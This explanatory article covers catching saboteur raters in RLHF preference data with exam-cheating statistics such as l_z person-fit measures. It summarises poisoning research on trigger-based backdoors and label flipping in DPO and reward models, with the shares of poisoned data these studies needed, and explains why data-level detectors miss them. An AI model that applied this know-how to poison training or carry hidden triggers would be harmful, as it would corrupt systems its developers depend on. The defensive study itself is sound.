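# Detecting saboteur raters in human feedback with the statistics of exam cheating

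## Human feedback, exam forensics and the idea of joining them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. AI companies pay raters, often through contracting firms, to compare or grade what a language model writes, then use those judgments to guide the model's further training. The method depends on raters giving their honest judgments. A saboteur is a rater who deliberately gives wrong labels to change the trained model. Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning.

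Testing organisations have dealt with a similar problem, cheating, for longer. Over several decades, their statisticians have built tests that flag suspicious candidates from their answers alone. The same tests could often detect saboteur raters who give wrong labels throughout their work or coordinate with each other, but a rater who is honest on everything except one narrow topic leaves very little evidence. Few studies have directly tested these methods on deliberate saboteurs in real preference data, so most of the evidence comes from exams, ordinary crowd workers and simulation.

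Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor who has worked for various AI companies and said they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but described the job as "getting paid to make AI worse". This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't show how common such raters are.

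### From the rater's screen to the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater picks the second answer. The resulting preference label records only the prompt, the two responses and which of them won. A company that wants to check its raters must also store who made the choice.

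Thousands of such records go into a reward model, which is typically a language model with its final output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the score of a response. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer has a score of 0.5. Their difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference.

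Training adjusts the scores to make the full set of recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label changes the difference between two scores, and a more surprising label changes it more. At a difference of 1.5, an honest label widens the gap with a strength of 0.18, while a reversed label narrows it with a strength of 0.82. The formula has no term for who made the choice or why, so a saboteur's label counts as much as anyone's. The large number of labels still gives the model some protection. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal.

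In the last stage, the AI writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the AI towards responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the AI from drifting too far from the model it started as. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the AI directly on the preference labels, but in both cases the AI learns from the labels which responses to favour.

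In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists three jobs for the workers it engages through data platforms: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Safety evaluation differs from preference selection because the rater judges whether a prompt or response is harmful or breaks a rule, and need not compare it with another. When the rule is written down, the label has something close to a right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022 in this respect. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters about violations of specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a small number for very poor work. A label that contradicts one of DeepMind's rules is plausibly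 an error, but it is much harder to say what would count as an error under the Anthropic design, where a saboteur could pass for someone with unusual views.

Detailed rules do not remove every doubt, because harmlessness and helpfulness can conflict, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A company also learns nothing from the rules about the people applying them. For the safety dataset in *SURE* (2026), the researchers hired workers through a data construction company and gave them detailed guidelines so that their backgrounds would not sway the labels. They did not require the company to pass on any information about those backgrounds. Such a buyer has little besides the labels, which is a large part of why methods that need only the labels are appealing.

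### Five raters whose labels can look alike

A rater's label may differ from everyone else's for several reasons, and malice is only one of them. Crowdsourcing research has long recognized this. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes a typical pool as a mixture of genuine experts, novices, biased workers and malicious annotators. For AI training, it helps to separate five kinds of rater.

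The saboteur gives wrong labels to change the model. Doing this reliably takes some skill, because the rater has to recognise the better response to avoid choosing it. Sabotage can be indiscriminate, with wrong labels spread across all of the rater's work, or targeted, with wrong labels only on a chosen topic or trigger phrase.

A careless rater does not try to get the label right. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) gives the example of "spammers" who always select the first option. Carelessness can be very common. In the crowd-work part of *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), the researchers reviewed all 2,363 submissions by hand and rejected 1,163, mainly because the worker gave no meaningful explanation for the label or had obviously copied and pasted one. These workers had all passed a screen requiring an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier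 jobs.

An unskilled rater who is trying to judge well may still prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, or the longer of two answers because it looks more helpful. These errors are consistent in direction and shared across raters, so they do not average out as random noise would, and they can look a lot like coordinated sabotage.

Dissenters understand the task but disagree with the majority. One user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long, and some tasks have no single correct preference. Filters aimed at bad raters can easily remove dissenters too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take inconsistency as a sign that the labels do not reflect genuine preferences, and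 they may well be right. But flipping that many verdicts also changes what the model will learn to treat as harmful, so anyone using such a filter should want to know how many of the removed raters were dissenters.

The fifth kind passes the work to a chatbot. Cox mainly reports on contractors on OpenAI projects who lost their jobs for doing this. A single project can include more than ten thousand people. Contractors who review other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. According to one internal document, they should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. The labels may be good, but two raters who use the same chatbot could agree far more often than expected by chance without ever having been in contact, which complicates detection.

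One person can move between these kinds of behaviour. The contractor who sometimes picked the worst response also said that at other times they paid no attention and chose at random, so they were a saboteur on some tasks and a careless rater on others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that changes in a rater's state during a job systematically distort the labels. Asking raters about their labels is of limited help. When Wu secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so an honest rater asked about a strange label may be unable to explain it or may defend a choice they never made.

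### The rater as a test taker

The link between exams and rating runs through item response theory, the standard mathematics of modern testing. An item is one exam question or one labelling task, and an item response model gives the probability that a particular person gets a particular item right. In its two-parameter form, which has two parameters for each item, the model is

P(correct) = σ(α(θ − β))

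where θ is the person's ability, β is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones. The curve is the same logistic function as in Bradley-Terry, except that the difference is now between a person and an item, where Bradley-Terry has two responses.

A person of ability 1 answers an item of difficulty 0 correctly with probability 0.73 if the item's discrimination is 1, and 0.88 if it is 2. With a discrimination of 2, a person of ability −1 is right with probability only 0.12. Someone guessing at random on a two-option task is right half the time, so a rater who is right 12% of the time has either misunderstood something consistently or is reversing the labels. The three-parameter version of the model adds a floor for lucky guesses. On a two-option task that floor would naturally be near one half, so a rater who stays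 well below it is doing something other than guessing.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, make the analogy explicit and treat crowd labelling as a test to which nobody yet has the answers. The correspondence looks like this:

| In an exam | In a rating job |
|---|---|
| Test taker | Rater |
| Question | Labelling task |
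| Answer key | Consensus label, inferred from all the raters of the item |
| Leaked question | Check question (a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary ones) that raters have learned to recognise |
| Copying and collusion | Raters coordinating their labels |

The third row is the weakest because the consensus comes partly from the people under suspicion. It is still workable with ordinary crowds. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated abilities and difficulties on six datasets with known true labels, both with and without using those labels, and the two sets of estimates were highly correlated on most of the datasets. They did not test the approach against saboteurs.

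Exams also have raters, the people who mark essays, so a rater of AI output can be compared to an examiner instead of a test taker. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) do this in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, treating the AI's output as the test taker and estimating each rater's severity. They applied their model to 15 raters who had scored AI-written and human-written summaries for OpenAI on seven-point scales. Some raters were consistently harsh or lenient, and one stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale. They also warn against assuming that exam markers and AI raters are alike. Testing companies use very large pools of trained and calibrated markers, many of whom make a career of it, so a few noisy ones do little harm. The pools behind AI data may be smaller, less trained and less motivated, in which case a few odd raters can matter a good deal.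 Treating the rater as an examiner suits scores on a scale, but treating the rater as a test taker is more natural for preference labels, where each task is a choice between two options.

### What exam forensics looks for

Exam forensics is meant to protect the meaning of test scores, because a score obtained by cheating does not measure what the test-taker knows. According to *Detection of Invalid Test Scores*, a report from LSAC, the council behind the American law school admission test, most high-stakes testing programmes look for unlikely patterns of right and wrong answers. The report lists copying and advance knowledge of the questions as possible causes, but also guessing and misreading, which are innocent, so a flagged pattern is a reason to investigate further.

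The methods fall roughly into three families. The first, person-fit statistics, measures how improbable a person's whole pattern of answers is under an item response model or a simpler ordering of the questions by difficulty. A candidate who misses the easy questions and solves the hard ones stands out. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, notes that researchers also use person-fit methods to find careless answers in surveys. This is encouraging for rating work, because many survey questions have no right answer either.

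Answer-similarity methods compare test takers with each other by counting identical answers. They often count identical wrong answers in particular, because two people who know the material will agree on the right ones anyway. LSAC has supported work that extends these methods from pairs to groups who share questions or answers before or during a test.

The remaining family deals with timing and leaked questions. Its evidence includes answers given too quickly, unusual numbers of revisions, and success concentrated on leaked questions. The boundaries between families are a matter of convention. For example, the *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests*, edited by Gregory Cizek and James Wollack for Routledge, groups similarity, copying and aberrant patterns together and treats tampering with answer sheets separately.

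These methods can be judged by their false positive rate, the share of innocent people they flag, and their power, the share of guilty people they flag. Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020), in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, measured both in a mock psychology exam at a university. They induced some of the students to cheat, so they knew who was guilty. They then computed 18 indicators for each student and combined them in a classification tree, a set of yes-or-no rules. The tree had a power of 42% and a false positive rate of about 1%. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but so few students cheated that a rule flagging nobody would have been nearly as accurate.

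The other quantity is the base rate, the share of all raters who are saboteurs. Nobody has a good estimate of it for AI training. It matters because when saboteurs are rare, even a test with a small false positive rate can flag more honest raters than saboteurs.

Strong evidence of a problem in a group may not show who is responsible. In spring 2026, an economics class at Brown University averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final, and the professor accused at least 50 students of using AI. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the scores of the 59 students who finished the course. The correlation between students' midterm and final scores was 0.06, when roughly 0.4 to 0.7 would be expected if the drop had an innocent explanation such as exam nerves or a harder final. Outside help on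 the midterm could explain the low correlation, but so could a final that tested largely different material, and the scores could not show which students, if any, had cheated. An AI company with a suspicious batch of labels could face the same problem. It can discard the batch on that evidence, but it would need more to dismiss a particular rater.

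## What corrupted labels do to a trained model

How sensitive a test for saboteurs must be depends on how many wrong labels it takes to change a model. If a third of the labels had to be wrong, a company could ignore the occasional saboteur and worry only about very large groups. If a few in a thousand were enough, one determined person might matter. Experiments support both possibilities, because the effect depends heavily on which labels are wrong.

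### Errors scattered at random

Wu made the best measurement of undirected corruption, using 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes on each version and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

The main outcome was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The margin halved with 16.3% wrong labels for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for the larger one (2 billion). Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels and by 4.5 points with 30%.

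The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose honest raters prefer response A with probability p, and someone reverses a random share s of all labels. The probability that a label favours A is then

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

If a pair has a score difference of 1.5, p is 0.82. Reversing 10% of the labels lowers p′ to 0.75 and the best-fitting difference to 1.12. Reversing 30% lowers the difference to 0.52. A stays ahead until half of the labels are reversed, so accuracy barely changes while the margin shrinks. In this example, the difference halves at about 22% corruption, which is between Wu's two estimates.

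A smaller margin can make a reward model worse at choosing between responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let the corrupted reward models pick the best, and scored the picks with a clean reward model. At 50% corruption, the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

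These thresholds are rough. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already noise before the swaps. Wu also did not run the full reinforcement learning stage. Companies typically use reward models of 7 billion parameters or more, which may tolerate more corruption if the difference between the two model sizes is part of a trend.

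In the last variation, Wu still swapped 30% of the labels but chose which pairs to swap. Swapping the clearest cases left the signal largely intact, while swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the reward model trained on swapped close calls disagreed with the clean one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same share was swapped at random. This is a problem for anyone looking for saboteurs, because close calls are also where a wrong label looks most like an honest difference of opinion.

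### Labels chosen for their effect

Research on deliberately poisoning preference data began in 2023 and 2024. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a particular word, and needed to poison about 4% of the data. Another early attack, RankPoison, flipped selected preference labels. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), this made models write longer but irrelevant answers. *GREAT* (2025) reports that poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough in this early work.

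Later experiments mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Before training, they added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the labels of those pairs. They then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

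In Llama 2 7B, reversing the 0.5% of pairs with the most influence on training, about 212 pairs, gave a harmfulness rating of 3.42 after five passes through the data. Reversing a random 0.5% gave only 2.26, and random pairs had to make up 4% of the data to have the same effect as the influential ones. The effect also depended on the length of training, and after two passes the influential 0.5% gave only 2.09. Finding the influential pairs required a model already trained on the clean data, which a rater would normally not have, and the pairs differed from one model to another.

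The attack was far weaker without a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues reversed labels without changing the prompts, they had to reverse 25% of the data, even using the most influential pairs, to match the effect of reversing a random 50%. They call 25% impractical in a real setting. The 25% figure is the more relevant one for a rater who can only choose between two responses to someone else's prompt.

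*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 language models of up to 14 billion parameters, again with triggers. One attack poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a model would mention a chosen name or subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the trigger appeared. The average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model to 82 in the most vulnerable, and larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones, so ordinary testing would have missed the change. But the attack required rewriting the preferred responses to include the name or subject, which a rater may be unable to do.

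Their other attack is closer to what a rater could do, because it used only reversed labels and a trigger. With 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset poisoned, helpfulness when the trigger was present fell by 21 to 58 points on the benchmark's scale, depending on the model. Honesty fell by at most 12 points. In a separate comparison on HH-RLHF, a training method designed for noisy labels reduced the average damage only slightly, from 30.0 points under ordinary DPO to 28.6.

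Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose linearly with the share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but their fitted lines don't support this very well at low shares. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, the line implies almost no effect when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. The implied mention rate is about 0.1% at a share of 0.5%, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%.

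*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach to offline training, which uses a fixed dataset collected beforehand. In the paper's simplified version of DPO, each reversed label can shift the training only by a limited amount, so any given change to the model requires a minimum number of reversed labels, and a bigger change requires more. The paper also cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of new pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. This is a reason to measure corrupted labels as a share of the data instead of an absolute number.

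Using real preference data, Yang and colleagues steered the model close to a chosen target by reversing 7 of 50 labels in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another. They had built each target so that some set of that many reversals would reach it. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find such a set when one exists, but not the minimum share of labels an attacker would have to reverse to achieve a realistic goal.

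Nearly all the attacks that work when a few per cent of the data or less is corrupted depend on a trigger in the prompt. Raters who write their own prompts, as adversarial testers do, can supply one. Other raters would need a trigger that already occurs in their tasks. This is plausible because Duan and colleagues used everyday words such as "fruit" and "CEO" as triggers for image generators, although they also supplied the prompts and the images. None of these experiments involved human saboteurs or a 2026 frontier model, so the percentages are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

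### From shares of labels to numbers of raters

If all raters do the same amount of work and each pair gets one label, the share of labels that are wrong through sabotage equals the share of raters who are saboteurs multiplied by the share of their labels that they reverse. The table uses this formula to convert the figures above into the share of raters who would have to be saboteurs.

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Saboteurs reverse every label | Saboteurs reverse one label in four | Saboteurs reverse one label in ten |
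|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% of raters | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 16.3% (Wu's lower threshold) | 16.3% | 65% | Impossible |

In a workforce of 1,000, the first column corresponds to 5, 10, 50 and 163 people. Undirected sabotage would require an implausibly large conspiracy or a very badly run project to reach Wu's thresholds. Careless raters could reach those thresholds more easily. Someone who picks at random is wrong about half the time, so a third of the workforce doing so would produce about 16% wrong labels.

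A small group, and sometimes one person, could supply the lower shares of corrupted labels. The 212 pairs in the DPO experiment would take a single rater less than four hours at one label a minute. If 100 raters had divided the 42,537 pairs equally, each would have labelled about 425, so one of them could have supplied all the poison with half of their work. A very large project is better protected, because with ten thousand equal contributors, 0.5% of the labels would come from fifty people, who would need to coordinate or happen to share a purpose. Workloads may be uneven, however, in which case a few prolific raters would supply a disproportionate share of the labels.

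Collecting several labels for each pair makes sabotage harder. Suppose three randomly assigned raters judge every pair, the majority decides, and honest raters always agree. Saboteurs who reverse every label then have to make up about 4% of the workforce to corrupt 0.5% of the verdicts, 6% to corrupt 1%, and 14% to corrupt 5%. In practice the protection is weaker, because honest raters often disagree and a single saboteur can tip a split vote. Using three raters also triples the cost of the labels. Wu describes one label per pair as the usual arrangement and argues for moving away from it.

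To stop the attacks in these experiments, a detector therefore has to find saboteurs when they make up 0.5% to 5% of raters, and possibly when most of each saboteur's work is honest.

### Whether raters have done this

A search of press coverage found no confirmed case of a rater deliberately corrupting labels to change a model. The closest is the account an anonymous contractor gave Cox, but nobody has shown that the contractor's choices affected a model. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's access to the rating workforce is a premise of their work, "not a verifiable fact".

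The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A company that caught a saboteur would have little reason to announce it, and some companies may not have looked. Deliberate corruption of 1% of the labels could also go unnoticed, since a much larger accidental error did for months. Wu recounts how a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, the dataset used in *PoisonBench*. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

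Some people want to damage AI models by corrupting their training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists with this aim and warns of collateral damage. One such campaign, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to serve corrupted material to the programs that collect training text from the web. That text would come from anonymous web pages and enter training at an earlier stage than raters' labels, so no statistic about raters could detect it. Such campaigns are relevant here only as evidence of motive, since someone with the same aim could also take a rating job.

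### Detectors that inspect the data

The obvious first defence, looking for bad labels without asking who made them, has not worked well. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three methods from research on image classifiers against their own attack, with 5% of the data poisoned. One method looks for examples that stand apart in the model's internal representation of the data, but the poisoned pairs did not. Another groups examples by the direction in which they push the training. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs had one to five pairs each, so deleting them would have made little difference.

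The remaining method removes examples based on how well the model fits them. Removing the worst-fitted 10% missed most of the poison. Removing the best-fitted examples caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attackers used their main method for choosing influential pairs, but it did poorly when they chose at random or by another rule. A defender would have to know which attack to expect and, against the main one, would have to delete the examples that look least suspicious.

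Duan and colleagues report more precise figures for BadReward, their attack on image generators, which poisoned 2% of the pairs. They tested six detectors, some looking for unusual images and others for unusual reward scores. The best detector caught 6.4% of the poisoned pairs when its threshold flagged 1% of clean pairs, and 23.8% when it flagged 5%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 2,000 poisoned, the stricter threshold would remove 128 poisoned pairs and 980 clean ones, leaving 1,872 poisoned pairs.

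Examining the raters would not have stopped BadReward either, because its raters are honest. The attackers submit pairs in which one image has alterations that people can hardly see but that affect the reward model. In a small blind study, the majority of three annotators preferred the altered image in 92% of 120 pairs, as the attackers intended. Rater statistics can help only when the rater is the attacker, so a company has to check where its material came from to catch an attacker who supplies it.

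Poisoning can also survive data-level defences outside preference data, as *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports for ordinary training examples made of a prompt and an answer.

Wu had more success by comparing whole models. A statistical test comparing five reward models trained on the suspect labels with five trained on clean ones detected corruption even at 10%. Comparing single models detected it in 64% of cases at 10% and in every case at 20%. But this method requires a version of the data that is known to be clean, and a company that had one would have little need for the test. It also shows only that something is wrong with the dataset, not which labels or raters are responsible.

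Another option is to limit the damage bad labels can do without trying to find them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes ranking all pairs by how much reversing their label could affect training, then removing the top K or giving them less weight, where K is the defender's upper limit on the number of reversed labels. For a simplified form of DPO, the paper proves a bound on how far any attack with at most K reversals can move the model. This is an advantage over the detectors, which have no such guarantee and which an attacker may learn to evade.

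The guarantee requires the defender to guess K, and if nobody has attacked, removing pairs discards honest labels and biases the model for no benefit. The defence helps most when the reversed labels are concentrated among the high-impact pairs. The ranking is the same whichever response the rater preferred, so it cannot identify saboteurs, who would go on to label the next dataset.

Honest people disagree about preferences so often that one odd label reveals almost nothing, so it makes sense to examine each rater's labels together. Suppose, in line with the HH-RLHF figure, that an honest rater agrees with a trusted reference label 63% of the time. A saboteur who reverses every judgment would then agree 37% of the time. Over 100 independent labels, the honest rater would be expected to agree on 63, give or take about 5, and the saboteur on 37. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large.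 If the saboteur reversed only five of the 100 labels, the expected number of agreements would be about 62, well within the normal range for an honest rater.

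## Person-fit statistics: is one test taker's pattern of answers believable?

A total score doesn't show which questions a person got right. Someone who gets six out of ten right has usually answered roughly the six easiest correctly. Missing the four easiest and solving the six hardest gives the same score, but honest work almost never produces that pattern. On an exam, it may mean that the candidate saw the hard questions in advance, and in a rating job, it could come from a rater who deliberately mislabels the clear-cut cases.

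A count of how often a rater agrees with a reference label misses this difference because it treats every disagreement alike. Person-fit statistics give the most weight to the most surprising answers. They were designed for exams, and adapting them to rating, which has no answer key, is a separate problem.

### The l_z statistic

In *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) report that there are more than forty person-fit statistics. One of the most popular is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It starts from the probability of a person's whole pattern of answers.

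For item i, let P_i be the probability that the person answers correctly, given their ability, and let X_i be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Item response models assume that a person's answers to different items are independent once their ability is fixed. The probabilities of the single answers therefore multiply, and their logarithms add up:

l = Σ [X_i log P_i + (1 − X_i) log(1 − P_i)]

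Here Σ stands for a sum over all items. A low l means an improbable pattern, but l also falls as a test gets longer, so it needs a standard of comparison. The natural one is the average l of honest people with the same ability, which has the same formula with P_i in place of X_i. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation gives

l_z = Σ (X_i − P_i) w_i / √( Σ w_i² P_i (1 − P_i) ), where w_i = log( P_i / (1 − P_i) )

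The weight w_i is the log-odds of a right answer, so it is positive for items the person will probably get right and negative for items they will probably get wrong. A wrong answer on an easy item gives a negative difference times a positive weight, and a right answer on a hard item gives a positive difference times a negative weight. Both products are negative and lower l_z, so strongly negative values indicate misfit.

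Suppose a person's true ability gives success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 on ten items. These add up to 6.2, so six right answers would be an ordinary score. The log-odds of success range from 2.944 for the easiest item to −1.386 for the hardest. If the person answers honestly, the log-odds of the items they get right add up to 7.501 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.492.

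Ann and Dan both have this ability and both get six items right. Ann misses the four hardest items. The log-odds of her right answers add up to 9.515, so her l_z is (9.515 − 7.501) / 1.492, or about +1.35. Dan misses the four easiest, so his sum is −1.386 and his l_z is about −5.96. The table also includes two people in between, who get six right as well.

| Person | Success probabilities of the missed items | Chance of exactly this pattern | l_z |
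|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 1 in 24 | +1.35 |
| Bea | 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 1 in 463 | −0.62 |
| Cal | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 | 1 in 6,300 | −2.37 |
| Dan | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 1 in 1.3 million | −5.96 |

If l_z followed the standard normal curve, 5% of honest people would score below −1.64 and 1% below −2.33. The 1% cutoff would not flag Bea for her single slip on the easiest item, but it would flag both Cal and Dan.

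An item with a success probability of exactly 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so the answer to it has no effect on l_z. Other statistics have the same limitation, including infit, which Rudner and colleagues chose for their analysis of NAEP, the American survey of school achievement, according to *Diagnosing Person Misfit*. Infit uses the squared difference between each answer and its probability, and at 0.5 that is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. This makes these statistics less useful for catching saboteurs, because wrong labels in Wu's experiments did the most damage on the closest calls, where an honest rater's chance of matching the consensus is nearest to one half.

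### Why the normal curve is a poor guide

Honest people's l_z would follow a normal curve if the test were infinitely long and the examiner knew each person's true ability. Real tests meet neither condition (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024, *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*), and the two failures have opposite effects.

A short test skews the distribution of l_z. On the ten-item test, l_z can't exceed Ann's +1.35, because no pattern is more probable than hers, but it can fall to about −6.80. This makes low values more common than the normal curve implies. An honest person with known ability has a 2.6% chance of an l_z as low as Cal's, but the normal curve gives 0.9%. A cutoff meant to flag 1% of honest people would therefore flag more than 2%.

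Estimating ability has the opposite effect. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that makes the person's answers most probable. This makes every pattern look somewhat more normal than it is, so l_z varies less than the curve assumes. In simulations of a 121-item test, Armstrong and colleagues set the cutoff to flag 5% of honest people if their true abilities were known. With estimated abilities, it flagged 3.5% of honest people of average ability and only 1.4% of those two standard deviations above average.

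Gorney and colleagues expect the skew to have the stronger effect at strict cutoffs, making a statistic of this type flag too many honest people, and the reduced variance to have the stronger effect at loose cutoffs, making it flag too few. Their simulations only partly support this. Two related statistics flagged slightly too many people at strict cutoffs on short tests, but l_z itself flagged too few at every level they tried, from 1% to 10%. At those levels, the main problem with using l_z without a correction is that it misses guilty people.

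### Snijders's correction

In 2001, Tom Snijders worked out how much variance the estimation of ability removes and adjusted the statistic to match. The corrected statistic is known as l_z*. Snijders's formula requires several auxiliary functions, and Sinharay has since derived a simpler one. The journal version of that article contained an error, and the corrected version of October 2026 gives

l_z* = Σ (X_i − P_i) w_i / √( Σ w_i² P_i (1 − P_i) − V (Σ P_i′ w_i)² )

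All the probabilities and weights now come from the estimated ability. V is the variance of that estimate, and P_i′ is the slope of the item's curve, or how fast the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The numerator is the same as before. The new term under the square root is the variance lost to estimation, which is large when the ability estimate is uncertain and the items' combined weight depends strongly on that estimate. Since the term can't be negative, the correction moves l_z away from zero or leaves it unchanged.

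If every item in the ten-item example has a discrimination of 1 and the estimated ability gives roughly the same ten probabilities, V is about 0.58 and the sum of P_i′ w_i is about 0.56, so the new term is 0.18. The variance falls from 2.23 to 2.05, and Dan's statistic goes from −5.96 to about −6.21. A change of this size can decide whether the test flags someone near the cutoff.

Sinharay also found that part of Snijders's original adjustment, a shift in the statistic's average, is unnecessary. The shift comes from one of Snijders's equations, which also adjusts the variance, and textbooks and software have copied it. The shift is zero with maximum likelihood estimates of ability, but with some other estimates it raises the false positive rate on short tests. Sinharay tested one of those other estimates on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 honest test takers each. On a 12-item test with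 a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the version with the shift flagged 1.6% of the test takers and the version without it flagged 1.2%. On a 72-item test, the rates were 1.3% and 1.1%.

Snijders's correction adjusts the variance but not the skew. In the simulations of Gorney and colleagues, l_z* often flagged more honest people than it should at the 1%, 2% and 5% levels. They therefore also subtract γ((l_z*)² − 1)/12, where γ is the skewness of the statistic, calculated from the same probabilities and weights. The equivalent adjustment for known ability changes Cal's l_z from −2.37 to −2.03. The normal curve then gives a probability of 2.1%, much closer to the true 2.6%, and Cal is no longer below the 1% cutoff.

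With both corrections, the false positive rate stayed close to the nominal rate without exceeding it, and it was similar for people of low and high ability. Gorney and colleagues recommend this version for any cutoff stricter than 10%, and people who could lose their jobs over a flag would presumably want a cutoff that strict.

### How many guilty people the corrected statistic catches

To measure power, Gorney and colleagues simulated a million test takers at each of three test lengths and made 10% of them misbehave in one of two ways. Some guessed on the easiest items, with a 20% chance of being right. Others had seen the hardest items in advance and got them right 90% of the time. In each group, the behaviour affected either a sixth or a third of the items. The table gives the share of these misbehaving test takers that l_z* flagged at the 1% level, with both corrections.

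| Behaviour | Share of items affected | 12 items | 36 items | 72 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on the easiest items | One sixth | 14% | 44% | 69% |
| Guessing on the easiest items | One third | 20% | 54% | 74% |
| Advance knowledge of the hardest items | One sixth | 5% | 24% | 52% |
| Advance knowledge of the hardest items | One third | 16% | 52% | 78% |

Test length matters most. The statistic missed at least four out of five guilty people in every group on 12 items, but caught more than half on 72. The corrections are worth making, because plain l_z caught only 36% of the people who had seen a sixth of the items on the 72-item test. Loosening the cutoff to the 5% level let the corrected statistic catch 75% of that group, but it also flagged up to five times as many honest people.

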